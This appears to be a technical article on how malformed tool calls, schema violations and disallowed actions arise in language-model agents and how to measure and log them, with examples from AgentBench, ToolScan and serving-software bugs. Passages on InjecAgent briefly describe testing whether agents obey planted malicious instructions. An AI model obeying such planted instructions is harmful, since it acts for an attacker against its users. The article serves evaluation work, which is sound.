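# Malformed tool calls and invalid actions in language-model agents: measuring them, reducing them, and telling which results they distort

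## How an agent's text becomes an action, and where it can fail

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and other software carries it out. The model produces only text, so the other software has to find an action in that text, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a command, and execute it. When a tool call is malformed or an action is invalid, this process fails, and the only result is an error message or nothing.

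The program around the model, called the harness, works in a loop. It builds a prompt from the task, a description of the available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes a continuation, and the harness's parser searches it for an action. The harness runs the action, adds the result (the "observation") to the record and starts the next round. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on rounds.

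*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the agent loop. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ contains all observations so far and all previous actions. This notation leaves out the parser. The policy picks from a set $A$ of actions, but a language model emits strings, so whoever builds the harness must write a function that maps strings to actions. That function is undefined for most strings, because most express no action. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and this function. A failure can also carry over if the harness keeps the rejected output in the record, because the failed call is then part of the model's input at every later step.

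### Two ways of writing a call

A prompted agent is a model that learns from its prompt how to write actions as plain text. Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, without changing its weights. Their prompts contained six worked examples for a question-answering dataset and three for a fact-checking dataset. Each example was a human-written sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, with actions in forms such as `search[entity]` and `finish[answer]`. A thought is free text that has no effect on the outside world. A single output therefore mixes free-form reasoning with a few characters that must parse exactly.

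LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building agents, turned the method into a template. The prompt in its *create_react_agent* has the model write three labelled lines: "Thought", "Action" with the name of one tool, and "Action Input" with the input for that tool. The harness then adds an "Observation" line containing the tool's result. A model that continued the pattern would write this line too and make up the result, so by default the harness stops the model as soon as it writes "Observation:".

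Suppose that a user asks a travel agent of this kind for a flight for two people from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 November 2026. The example is an invention, and it will serve for the rest of this section. A correct output looks like this:

```
Thought: I need flights from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 November for two people.
Action: search_flights
Action Input: {"origin": "LIS", "destination": "OSL", "date": "2026-11-12", "passengers": 2}
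```

The other way is native function calling. Here the developer has trained the model to emit tool calls in a fixed format, and the server hands them to the harness as structured data. The tester declares each tool in a tool schema, which lists its name, its arguments, their types and the required fields. In the style of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for programmers, the flight search would have this schema:

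```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "Lists flights between two airports on one day.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter airport code"},
      "destination": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter airport code"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Departure date, YYYY-MM-DD"},
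      "passengers": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date", "passengers"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The last line of the parameters forbids any argument that the schema does not list. The harness sends the schema along with the user's request, and the reply contains an item of this kind:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
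  "name": "search_flights",
  "arguments": "{\"origin\": \"LIS\", \"destination\": \"OSL\", \"date\": \"2026-11-12\", \"passengers\": 2}"
}
```

The harness decodes the arguments, runs its own flight-search code and sends the result back under the same `call_id`. The model then answers the user or makes another call.

Native function calling still involves parsing, but the provider's server does it instead of the tester's harness. According to OpenAI, the server inserts the tool definitions into the model's instructions "in a syntax the model has been trained on". The model reads those definitions as text and writes its call as text.

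The structured reply doesn't always fit the schema either. OpenAI promises reliable adherence only in strict mode and describes everything else as best effort. The older of its two programming interfaces, Chat Completions, leaves strict mode off unless the programmer asks for it. The newer one, Responses, which GPT-6 Astra requires for tool calling, converts each schema to strict mode where it can and otherwise falls back to best effort. Two laboratories that both report "native function calling" may therefore have tested under different guarantees.

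### One flight search, six outputs

A tool call has to pass four checks before it has any effect. Some harnesses merge the checks or run them in a different order, but each one catches a different fault.

The first check is whether the parser can find a call in the text. Here is an output that fails it:

```
Thought: I need flights from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 November for two people.
Action: search_flights("LIS", "OSL", "2026-11-12", 2)
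```

Any programmer can see what this means, but LangChain's parser cannot use it because it searches for a single pattern, which requires the label "Action:" followed at some point by the label "Action Input:". The equivalent component in NVIDIA's *nat.agent.react_agent.output_parser* has an error message for this case, "Invalid Format: Missing 'Action Input:' after 'Action:'". A malformed call is an output from which no call can be parsed.

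Strong models also produce malformed actions. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of eight environments for agents, gives an example from GPT-4 in a database task. GPT-4 had to change a sports team's capacity to 45,000, and the instructions required the word "Action" followed by an SQL statement. Instead, it explained what an UPDATE statement is, gave a generic template with placeholder names, listed the right table, column and value in prose, and closed with "Let's execute this operation" without having provided an operation to execute. Liu, Yu and colleagues guess that training had fixed certain output patterns in the model, which then overrode the instructions. The tutorial tone of the answer fits that guess, though one example can't establish it.

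Whether an output is malformed depends on the harness as much as on the output. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the data they read, and its longer prompt forbids the model to wrap its JSON in backticks. A different LangChain parser accepts a call only if it is between triple backticks, and otherwise reports that it found no action. A call that follows *InjecAgent*'s rule therefore fails in that parser. Each harness may be consistent with its own prompt, but problems arise when someone changes the prompt or the parser without changing the other, or compares scores from the two harnesses as if they used the same format.

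The second check is whether the names exist:

```
Thought: I need flights from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 November for two people.
Action: find_flights
Action Input: {"origin": "LIS", "destination": "OSL", "date": "2026-11-12", "passengers": 2}
```

The parser can extract this call, but no tool is named `find_flights`. An invented argument name, such as `departure_date` instead of `date`, fails in the same way. In OpenAI's sample code, the dispatcher, which matches each call to the program that should run it, raises an "Unknown function" error for any name not on its list. A model that isn't calling a tool may still write a placeholder where the tool name belongs. The InjecAgent prompt prohibits "None" and "N/A" as actions, presumably because models had produced them.

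The third check compares the arguments with their declared types and looks for missing required fields:

```
Thought: I need flights from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 November for two people.
Action: search_flights
Action Input: {"origin": "LIS", "destination": "OSL", "date": "2026-11-12", "passengers": "two"}
```

A schema violation is a call that parses but has a function name, argument name or type that the schema does not allow, or lacks a field it requires. For example, the model might supply a word for the number of passengers when the schema requires an integer.

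Whether an error counts as a malformed call or a schema violation can depend on where the harness decodes the JSON. The InjecAgent prompt warns against adding a comment after the JSON object, such as a `#` followed by an explanation. A harness that decodes the JSON while parsing rejects that output as malformed. LangChain's parser for the Thought and Action format passes on everything after "Action Input:" as one string, including the comment, so the error appears only when the tool reads its input. Anyone comparing error counts from two harnesses needs to know where each one decodes the JSON.

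The fourth check is whether the environment permits the action now. Suppose that the travel site accepts searches only after the agent has used another tool, `sign_in`, and that the agent has not yet done so:

```
Thought: I need flights from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 November for two people.
Action: search_flights
Action Input: {"origin": "LIS", "destination": "OSL", "date": "2026-11-12", "passengers": 2}
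```

This output is identical to the correct one from before. The fault is that the site's current state does not permit the call, which no one could tell from the text alone. A call that fits the schema but that the environment does not permit in its current state is a disallowed action. The term "invalid calls" covers malformed calls, schema violations and disallowed actions.

Benchmarks built on games and websites give agents many chances to attempt disallowed actions, because the permitted moves change from turn to turn. In the shopping task of AgentBench, the prompt lists the buttons available in each round, and a click on anything else has no effect. Yao and colleagues give an example from a simulated kitchen, where an agent that does not write out its thoughts keeps issuing commands about a pepper shaker in a sink that contains none. The commands are grammatical, but the agent has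 lost track of what is in the room.

The categories can also overlap in text games. In a household task, GPT-4 searched for a bar of soap, gave up and wrote as its action "Task failed. No soapbar found in the room." The environment had no action for giving up and returned "Nothing happens." GPT-4 went on looking, found the soap on the countertop and finished the task, so an invalid call does not always make the agent fail. The message about giving up could be classed as a nonexistent command or as a disallowed move, and the distinction matters little when the game alone determines what counts as a command. AgentBench uses the label "Invalid Action" for both schema violations and disallowed actions, and "Invalid Format" for malformed calls.

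Now an output that passes all four checks:

```
Thought: I need flights from Lisbon to Oslo for two people.
Action: search_flights
Action Input: {"origin": "LIS", "destination": "OSL", "date": "2026-12-11", "passengers": 2}
```

If a user asks for flights on 12 November and the agent enters 11 December, the site still returns a list of flights, because the date is real and correctly formatted. No parser or schema can catch this error, because the date is wrong only in relation to the user's request.

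Finally, the model may write no call:

```
There are usually several flights on that route. Would you prefer to leave in the morning?
```

When a model asks the user a clarifying question instead of calling a tool, native function calling treats the output as an ordinary reply. OpenAI's default setting lets the model make zero, one or several calls, and a tester who wants at least one has to set the tool choice to "required". In the Thought and Action format, the same question is an error because it has neither an "Action" nor a "Final Answer" label, and LangChain's parser reports that it could not parse the output. A harmless question can therefore be counted as a malformed call. Conversely, if a harness treats every output without a recognisable call as the agent's final answer, it counts a botched call as a decision not to act. Outputs without a recognisable call need to be counted separately,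 because a parser that only reports "no call found" can't distinguish clarifying questions, refusals and broken calls, though a person reading the transcript usually can.

### Why the difference matters

Two models could each score 50% on a test of a hundred flight searches for different reasons. The first always writes a well-formed call but gets the date wrong fifty times. The second gets every date right but leaves out the "Action Input" line fifty times. A parser that accepted calls without that line would raise the second model's score to 100% and leave the first's at 50%.

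The wrong date is evidence about the model, because the harness carried out exactly what the model mistakenly wrote. A malformed call is much weaker evidence. Sometimes the surrounding text shows what the model intended, as with `search_flights("LIS", "OSL", "2026-11-12", 2)`, but the score does not record it. In the GPT-4 database example, nobody can know whether a correct SQL statement would have followed, since the model never wrote one. Most schema violations are also weak evidence, though they show more of what the model intended. Disallowed actions are harder to interpret. The search before signing in could mean that the model had lost track of the site's state, or that nobody had told it about signing in.

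Writing a usable call can reasonably be counted as part of an agent's job. Liu and colleagues attribute invalid formats and invalid actions mostly to poor instruction following, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that invalid outputs reflect a lack of capability. That view is right for someone deciding whether to deploy a particular model in a particular harness, because a travel agent that can't submit a search is no use, whatever it meant to submit. But agent tests are often used to support a broader claim, that a model cannot do a certain kind of work or will not do a certain kind of harm, and that claim has to hold when the harness changes. If the failures came from poor format compliance, the ability to express an intended action in the form the harness accepts, the claim may no longer hold with a new parser or a model trained on the format.

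In safety tests, this confusion can make a model look safer than it is. An agent that tries to follow an attacker's planted instruction but garbles the call does no harm, so a simple tally would count it as having resisted. Zhan and colleagues excluded such outputs from their main measure because they could not classify them as either successful or unsuccessful attacks. However, their definition of an invalid output is broader than the one used here. It also includes outputs with no substantive content and calls that needlessly repeat the tool the user had asked for, even though such calls may parse correctly.

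LangChain now warns that its Thought and Action agent is an older design, poorly suited to production. But people still cite published scores from prompted agents as facts about models. It is unclear how much of the apparent inability or safety in those results was due to calls that never ran.

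## Measuring the invalid-call rate and finding what causes it

A tester has to count the calls that never ran, sort them by type of error, and check whether the model caused them. The tester has to choose a denominator first, because that choice can change the reported rate severalfold.

### Four rates from one set of runs

Suppose that a tester puts the travel agent through 100 bookings. The agent takes 1,000 turns (a turn is one output of the model) and attempts 2,000 calls, since it often looks up the outward and return flights in the same turn. Forty of the calls are invalid. They fall in 32 turns and 15 bookings, and in five bookings the harness gives up after the invalid call. The numbers are made up, but they show how far the rates can drift apart:

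| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls per attempted call | 40 / 2,000 | 2.0% |
| Turns with at least one invalid call | 32 / 1,000 | 3.2% |
| Episodes with at least one invalid call | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Episodes ended by an invalid call | 5 / 100 | 5% |

The per-call rate can be compared between tasks of different lengths, but the rate of episodes with at least one invalid call cannot, because an agent that makes more calls has more chances to get one wrong. The last row matters most to someone judging a published score. If invalid calls ended five bookings, a more forgiving parser could have raised the success rate by about five percentage points, perhaps a little more if rejected calls also used up rounds in the other ten. The tester sometimes has to decide whether an invalid call ended an episode, for example when an agent repeats a rejected call for its last ten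 rounds before reaching the round limit. The tester has to state that decision with the result.

The word "attempted" in the first row includes malformed calls. These calls can't be parsed, so a harness that divides by the number of calls it parsed leaves them all out of the denominator, and often out of the numerator too. The tester has to add them back.

Published error rates do not always use the denominator that their description suggests. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 150 tool-use queries, describes its error scores as the percentage of API calls without a given error, but its formula divides the number of faulty calls by the maximum number of steps allowed per query and subtracts the result from 1. With a limit of 20 steps, a model that makes one faulty call out of five scores 0.95, although only 0.80 of its calls were clean. A model that stops early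 therefore scores higher than one that makes the same share of errors over more calls.

### How a small rate grows over a long run

Let $p$ be the probability that a call is invalid and $n$ the number of calls that a run needs. If the first invalid call ends the run, and each call fails independently of the others, the share of runs that survive is

$$S = (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 50$, $S = 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. The harness would record an average of about 32 calls per run before stopping. A paper could correctly report that 2% of those calls were invalid or that 64% of the runs ended in an invalid call.

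Most harnesses allow at least one retry. Let $r$ be the probability that the retry is invalid as well, given that the first attempt was. A call now ends the run only if both attempts fail, so

$$S = (1-pr)^n.$$

If the retry is independent of the first attempt, $r$ equals $p$ and $S = (1-0.0004)^{50} \approx 0.98$, so one retry almost removes the problem. But a model that got the format wrong once may well get it wrong again. If half of the retries fail too, $S = 0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, and if the model repeats the same mistake every time, $S$ falls back to 0.36. A tester therefore has to measure $r$ before claiming that retries make invalid calls harmless. A log of second attempts is enough to measure it.

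Calls within a benchmark are not independent either. Suppose nine tasks in ten never provoke an invalid call, while in the remaining tenth one call in five is invalid, perhaps because a tool there has an awkward schema. The average rate over all the calls that the runs need is still 2%, but about 90% of the 50-call runs survive, because nearly all the losses fall on the same tasks. The formula helps show how bad the losses could get. Once the runs are finished, the tester should count the episodes ended by an invalid call and list the tasks they came from.

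A short test can also miss a low invalid-call rate. An agent that makes invalid calls 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of making none in 150 calls. Ruling out a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level therefore takes about 150 calls with no invalid ones, and ruling out 1% takes about 300. Both numbers are higher if the errors cluster.

### Sorting the errors

A rate doesn't tell anyone what to fix. Kokane and colleagues sort tool-use errors into seven types, and only some of them are invalid calls:

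| ToolScan type | Example or definition | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Format Error | The output is not in the required format | Malformed call |
| Incorrect Function Name | The model invents a function that is not on the list | Schema violation |
| Incorrect Argument Name | `releasestart` instead of `startyear` in a film search | Schema violation |
| Incorrect Argument Type | The text `"True"` instead of the Boolean value `True` | Schema violation |
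| Incorrect Argument Value | Jokes about the workplace when the user asked for food, or a required argument left out | Valid call with wrong content, or schema violation |
| Repeated API Calls | The model makes exactly the same call again | Usually a valid call |
| Insufficient API Calls | The model looks up a film but not where to stream it, though the user asked for both | Missing call |

The fifth row prevents readers from getting an invalid-call rate from ToolScan's results, because it combines two kinds of error in a single score and readers cannot separate them. It includes missing required arguments, which are schema violations that software can detect, and mistakes about the task, such as a joke about the wrong subject. The taxonomy also has no type for disallowed actions.

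Even so, the scores show why sorting is worthwhile. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from Mistral AI, scored 0.99 on format but only 0.60 on argument types and 0.62 on argument values, so a better parser would hardly have helped it. It completed 40% of the queries. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did worse on format (0.43) than on argument types (0.73), and completed 32%. These are old models, tested with one worked example in the prompt and error messages after each faulty call, so the figures are a poor guide to agents in 2026.

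Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with separate error types. Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.10 on format and 0.20 on function names. Under the printed formula, that means 90% of the permitted steps had format errors and 80% had wrong function names, so at least 70% must have counted as both. But if no call can be parsed from an output, there is no function name to check. Either the types overlap or the calculation differed from the printed formula. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by running the checks in a fixed order and labelling each call by the first check it fails.

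Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, were interested in which errors doom a run. They collected 170 failed runs from 11 task settings, including retail customer service, cloud-incident diagnosis and web research. Annotators marked the failures in each run and then picked out the critical one, the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. One of the nine categories is "Invalid Invocation", which covers malformed inputs, missing arguments and values that fail schema validation. A checklist of four questions pins it down:

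- Did the agent attempt a call with concrete arguments?
- Did the tool or runtime explicitly report a parsing, validation, schema or syntax error?
- Is the cause something other than a network or service failure?
- Is it something other than a login, paywall or CAPTCHA block?

Under the last question, the flight search before signing in would probably count as "Guardrails Triggered", a separate category, even though the agent could have avoided the block by calling `sign_in`. "Invalid Invocation" is therefore narrower than "invalid call", which also includes disallowed actions.

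An invalid invocation was the critical failure in one of the 170 runs, which amounts to 2.2% of the runs in one group and none in the other three. This is strong evidence against blaming invalid calls for most of these agents' failures. Invalid calls may still have been common, because a call that the agent corrected on the next step would not be critical. The result also depends on the harness. When Barke and colleagues ran their automated diagnosis on 1,022 runs from an older dataset, invalid invocations featured prominently in some agent frameworks, though a model assigned those labels without a human annotator.

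### When a validator should replace a model as judge

Many evaluators now hand transcripts to a language model and ask it what went wrong. For schema violations this is a poor choice, because the schema already settles the answer. A deterministic validator, a short program that applies fixed rules, gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing. In outline:

```python
def classify(output, tools, state):
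    call = parse(output)
    if call is None:
        return "no call found"
    if call.name not in tools:
        return "schema violation: unknown function"
    errors = schema_errors(call.arguments, tools[call.name].schema)
    if errors:
        return "schema violation: " + errors[0]
    if not permitted(call, state):
        return "disallowed action"
    return "valid"
```

Existing libraries can implement `schema_errors`, but the tester has to supply `permitted`, either by writing a rule or by reading the environment's response.

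*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Its diagnostic tool, AgentScope, has a failure type called "Invocation Issue". The paper formally defines a run as having this failure if any call fails `schemaOK`, a function that compares the call with the tool's specification, but it implements `schemaOK` as a prompt to a general-purpose language model. Across 20 sampled runs, the check needed about 17 model calls per run at roughly two seconds each. An ordinary rule-based validator would take a fraction of a second and give the same result every time.

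A model is useful for this check because the check also covers things a simple schema may leave out, such as combinations of arguments that don't work together. Once someone has written those rules down, code can check them too. The categories overlap because AgentScope's "Execution Failure" includes failures due to invalid input, so the same rejected call could fit both.

Model judges are also weak at assigning a failure type. In 303 runs into which Bi and colleagues had deliberately injected failures, AgentScope chose the correct type from its ten options 42–46% of the time. AgentRx gives a GPT-5 judge a log of rule violations as evidence, and its best settings identified the critical failure category in 46–66% of runs, depending on the domain. Both results are for the harder task of explaining a whole run, and neither isolates schema errors. But one mistake Barke and colleagues describe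 is directly relevant to invalid calls. A database query failed because of a fault at the endpoint, but most of the evidence in the log concerned how the agent had formed the query, and the judge misclassified the failure. A status code from the database would have shown where the fault was.

Rules can cover more than the schema. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) turn company manuals into checks on the sequence of calls. The basic checks are `call`, which requires a particular call, and `no_call`, which forbids one. Other operators constrain the order. In their hardware-purchasing example, an agent must check the inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker, and it must not create a purchase order for a monitor that is in stock. They prefer such checks because model judges struggle with ordering rules and forbidden actions over long runs. A language model writes the checks,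 so a logic solver then compares them with an independently generated model of the manual. This catches many contradictions, but it misses errors when both versions misread the manual in the same way.

A human or a model still has to read outputs labelled "no call found", and has to check valid calls for wrong content unless the benchmark supplies the right answer. A validator can also be consistently wrong. For example, if it checks calls against a newer schema than the one in the prompt, it will reject calls that followed the instructions.

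### Counting the calls that never came

A validator checks only the calls an agent makes, so an agent that makes no calls has no invalid ones. Counting missing calls requires a separate measure, with a reference that shows when a call was due.

Kokane and colleagues used human annotations listing the possible routes to each answer, and scored a model against the route that gave it the fewest errors. Making too few calls was the most common error overall. GPT-4o scored 0.94 on format but 0.59 on making enough calls. They saw two causes, neither of which would show up in an invalid-call rate. GPT models often answered the first part of a query and stopped, and models confused similar functions and ignored some of the user's constraints.

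Better formatting doesn't guarantee the right number of calls. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, reports a comparison from the multiple-function category of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. Models in native function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, against 21 for prompted models. The review doesn't give enough detail to tell missing calls from surplus ones, so the comparison is a reason to count both.

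### Ruling out the serving software

A server usually sits between the model and the harness, and a fault in the server can look exactly like a fault in the model. Three parts of the server matter most. The chat template is a small program that turns the messages and tool declarations into the single string the model receives as input. The tool-call parser turns the model's text back into structured calls. Quantisation stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change the model's output.

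With an open-weight model, a tester can hold the model fixed and vary the server. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, did this after users complained about unreliable tool calls from Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each provider of the model and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own service. It reports two measures. Schema accuracy is the share of triggered tool calls whose arguments satisfy the schema. Trigger similarity concerns whether the provider called a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's service did. If $P$ is the share of the provider's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and $R$ the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider also made, the measure is

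$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Moonshot's results of 15 November 2025 for the version called K2-0905 include the following:

| Deployment | Calls triggered | Calls that fit the schema | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% | At least 80% |
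| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

Two labs testing "Kimi K2" that week could have found invalid-call rates of 0% and 28%. In Groq's row, every call was valid, but the decisions about when to call a tool differed clearly from the reference, so missing calls need a separate count.

Trigger similarity measures agreement with the reference, not correctness, and the reference itself varies. When Moonshot ran its own service several times, the runs agreed with one another at an average $F_1$ of 84%, or 76% for the later K2 Thinking model, which it tested at a higher sampling temperature. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 80% and 73% respectively. A provider that does well on one model may do worse on the next. DeepInfra, for example, had 100% schema accuracy on K2-0905 but 86.91% on K2 Thinking.

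The causes behind one of these rows are public. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, written by an outside contributor, traces K2-0905's failures on vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving models. At first the model triggered only 248 calls there, 30 of them invalid, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. Most of the shortfall came from missing calls rather than invalid ones.

The main cause was a missing argument. Kimi's chat template takes an argument that ends the prompt with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the arguments that a template function names explicitly. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued in plain text instead of starting a reply. The contributor found this by building the prompt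 outside vLLM and sending the finished string to a lower-level interface, which made most of the failures disappear.

A subtler fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. vLLM converted an empty message into a list with one empty text item. The template was written to handle a string, so it printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.

In the remaining case, the model wrote a usable call but the parser discarded it. Kimi's format identifies a call with a label such as `functions.search:2`. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead, often because earlier messages contained labels in that style. vLLM's parser tried to split the label at the full stop, found none, and raised an error, so the call was lost even though the label contained the function name. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming the old labels before passing them to the model.

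After the template fixes, vLLM triggered 1,325 calls, and its trigger similarity of 83.57% was about as high as Moonshot's agreement with itself. But the share of triggered calls that were invalid had doubled, from 12% to 24%, so someone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that the fixes had made things worse.

The contributor found that the remaining 318 invalid calls came from the model calling tools that the current request did not declare, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to block undeclared tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The perfect score in the first row of the table therefore measures the model and the Enforcer together, and the Enforcer may hide mistakes the model would otherwise make. Five other deployments had schema accuracies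 between 72% and 73%, which suggests that they lacked the same safeguard, though Moonshot gives no cause for their errors.

There is less evidence on quantisation. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces the successor to the K2 verifier, names quantisation as a source of degradation and uses long mathematical answers to expose it, but gives no figure for its effect on tool calls. It attributes a significant portion of the anomalous benchmark scores for K2 Thinking to wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next token. Running the same requests at full and reduced precision, with the template, parser and decoding parameters unchanged, would test whether quantisation is the cause.

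Moonshot has published half of its test requests, which testers can reuse for such a comparison. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, a version of the test for an open-source evaluation toolkit, replays 2,000 of them against any provider of the model. For other open models, testers can make the same comparison by sending a few hundred requests from their own benchmark to both the developer's service and the server under test.

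Invalid calls are harder to investigate in closed models. Google's Gemini interface gives each reply a finish reason, which is a code for why generation stopped. One of these codes is `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`. Public knowledge of it comes largely from developers' complaints, which can show what happens but not how often it happens to other users.

In *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL on function-response continuation with large context (gemini-3.1-pro-preview, reproducible)*, one developer describes a conversation that broke down after the first tool result. The next reply had the finish reason MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL, with empty text and no call, and the interface raised no error. This happened on 91 of 99 affected items and recurred on every retry. A participant in *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI* found that an identical request worked about 70% of the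 time. In the retry formula, $r$ would be about 1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. For a 50-call run with a first-attempt invalid-call rate of 2%, survival would be 36% in the first case and 74% in the second.

The MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL code doesn't show what caused the failure. The first developer suspected the model or Google's interface, because two different, correctly formed ways of continuing the conversation had failed in the same way. A reply in *Cursor throws 'MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL' when using Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash*, on the forum of the code editor Cursor, tentatively blames the way Cursor formats its calls. Users in *Function call tool with 'additionalProperties' in 'parameters_json_schema' fail with MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL* link the failure to a single keyword in the tool schema, but someone who tried their code with the latest version of Google's programming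 library could not reproduce it. An evaluator who counts every such reply as a model error is therefore guessing, and treating the empty text as a final answer is a worse mistake.

### What the log has to hold

None of this diagnosis is possible from a log that contains only successful calls and final scores. For every attempt, the harness should store the model's raw text, the call that the parser extracted, the validator's verdict, any repair and the number of retries so far. For the flight search with a word in place of a number, an entry could look like this:

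```json
{
  "episode": 17,
  "step": 4,
  "retries_so_far": 0,
  "finish_reason": "stop",
  "raw_text": "Action: search_flights\nAction Input: {\"origin\": \"LIS\", \"destination\": \"OSL\", \"date\": \"2026-11-12\", \"passengers\": \"two\"}",
  "parsed_call": {
    "name": "search_flights",
    "arguments": {"origin": "LIS", "destination": "OSL", "date": "2026-11-12", "passengers": "two"}
  },
  "verdict": "schema violation",
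  "detail": "passengers: expected integer, found string",
  "repair": {"passengers": 2},
  "executed": true
}
```

The raw text lets someone else rerun the count with a different parser, the most direct way to find out how many failures the original parser caused. The verdict must refer to the call before repair. If the harness silently changes "two" to 2 and records only the result, the invalid-call rate will miss that mistake however often the model makes it. Each retry needs its own entry, because a single entry for the final attempt would hide both the first failure and the value of $r$. Barke and colleagues keep a similar record in AgentRx, which logs each rule violation with its step number and evidence so that a person can check the verdict.

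Some facts apply to the whole run: the provider, the versions of the serving engine and programming library, the numerical precision, the decoding parameters, the tool schemas as sent, and the exact version of the chat template. The model's name isn't enough to identify the template version. Moonshot corrected K2-0905's template after release, and copies from before and after the change have the same name. For hard cases, the vLLM contributor recommends logging the token IDs that the model received, because only they show the exact prompt with certainty.

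The provider of a hosted model may not return the raw text of a rejected call. In *Have any one encountered gemini 2.0 flash tool calling MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL*, a developer posted a reply whose fields for tool calls and invalid tool calls were both empty. The rejected text appeared only in a separate finish message. It contained two product-price lookups, each inside a Python `print` command, with nothing separating them. A harness that counted entries in the invalid-call field would have recorded none, so it should save the finish reason and finish message with every reply. If the provider returns neither the call nor its text, the harness should record the cause as unknown.

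## What AgentBench and later benchmarks recorded

AgentBench is an early, detailed record of how invalid calls affected agent runs. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in eight environments and recorded why each run stopped. Eight of the models were commercial, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the other 19 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The scores are now of little use for judging current agents, but the record is still useful because it shows how a benchmark's rules can turn a formatting error into a failed task.

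AgentBench prompted all 27 models to write a thought and an action in the same turn, usually after showing them a simple worked example. It ran them at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely next token. The harness kept the original instructions in the prompt but dropped the oldest turns once the history passed about 3,500 tokens.

A run could end in five ways:

- Complete: the run finished normally, whether or not the answer was right.
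- Invalid Format: a malformed call.
- Invalid Action: a schema violation or a disallowed action.
- Task Limit Exceeded: the agent reached the maximum number of turns or kept repeating itself.
- Context Limit Exceeded: the record outgrew the model's context window, which happened only to two older OpenAI models.

### How the runs ended

The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each way, next to the average score of the 27 models. The score is a success rate in the operating-system, database and household tasks, and a measure of partial success in most of the others.

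| Environment | Average score | Complete | Invalid Format | Invalid Action | Turn limit | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 13.0 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 3.5 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
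| Household | 13.0 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Web shopping | 30.7 | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

A run counts as "Complete" if it ends normally, whether or not the agent solved the task. In the operating-system tasks, 75.0% of runs ended normally but only 10.8% succeeded, so most of the failures were wrong answers in a usable form. In the household tasks the two percentages are nearly equal, because a run ends normally only when the agent has reached its goal.

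In AgentBench, more than half of the database runs ended in Invalid Format. Liu and colleagues point to a strict format check that allowed no retries. They also suspect that the models fell back on familiar output patterns because the task resembled their training data.

GPT-4's failed attempt to change a team's capacity, described earlier, lacked the "Action" label, so the parser found no call. If the parser had accepted any SQL in a code block, the attempt would still have failed on that turn, because the database would have received a template with placeholder names. But GPT-4 would have received an error message that it could have used to correct the query.

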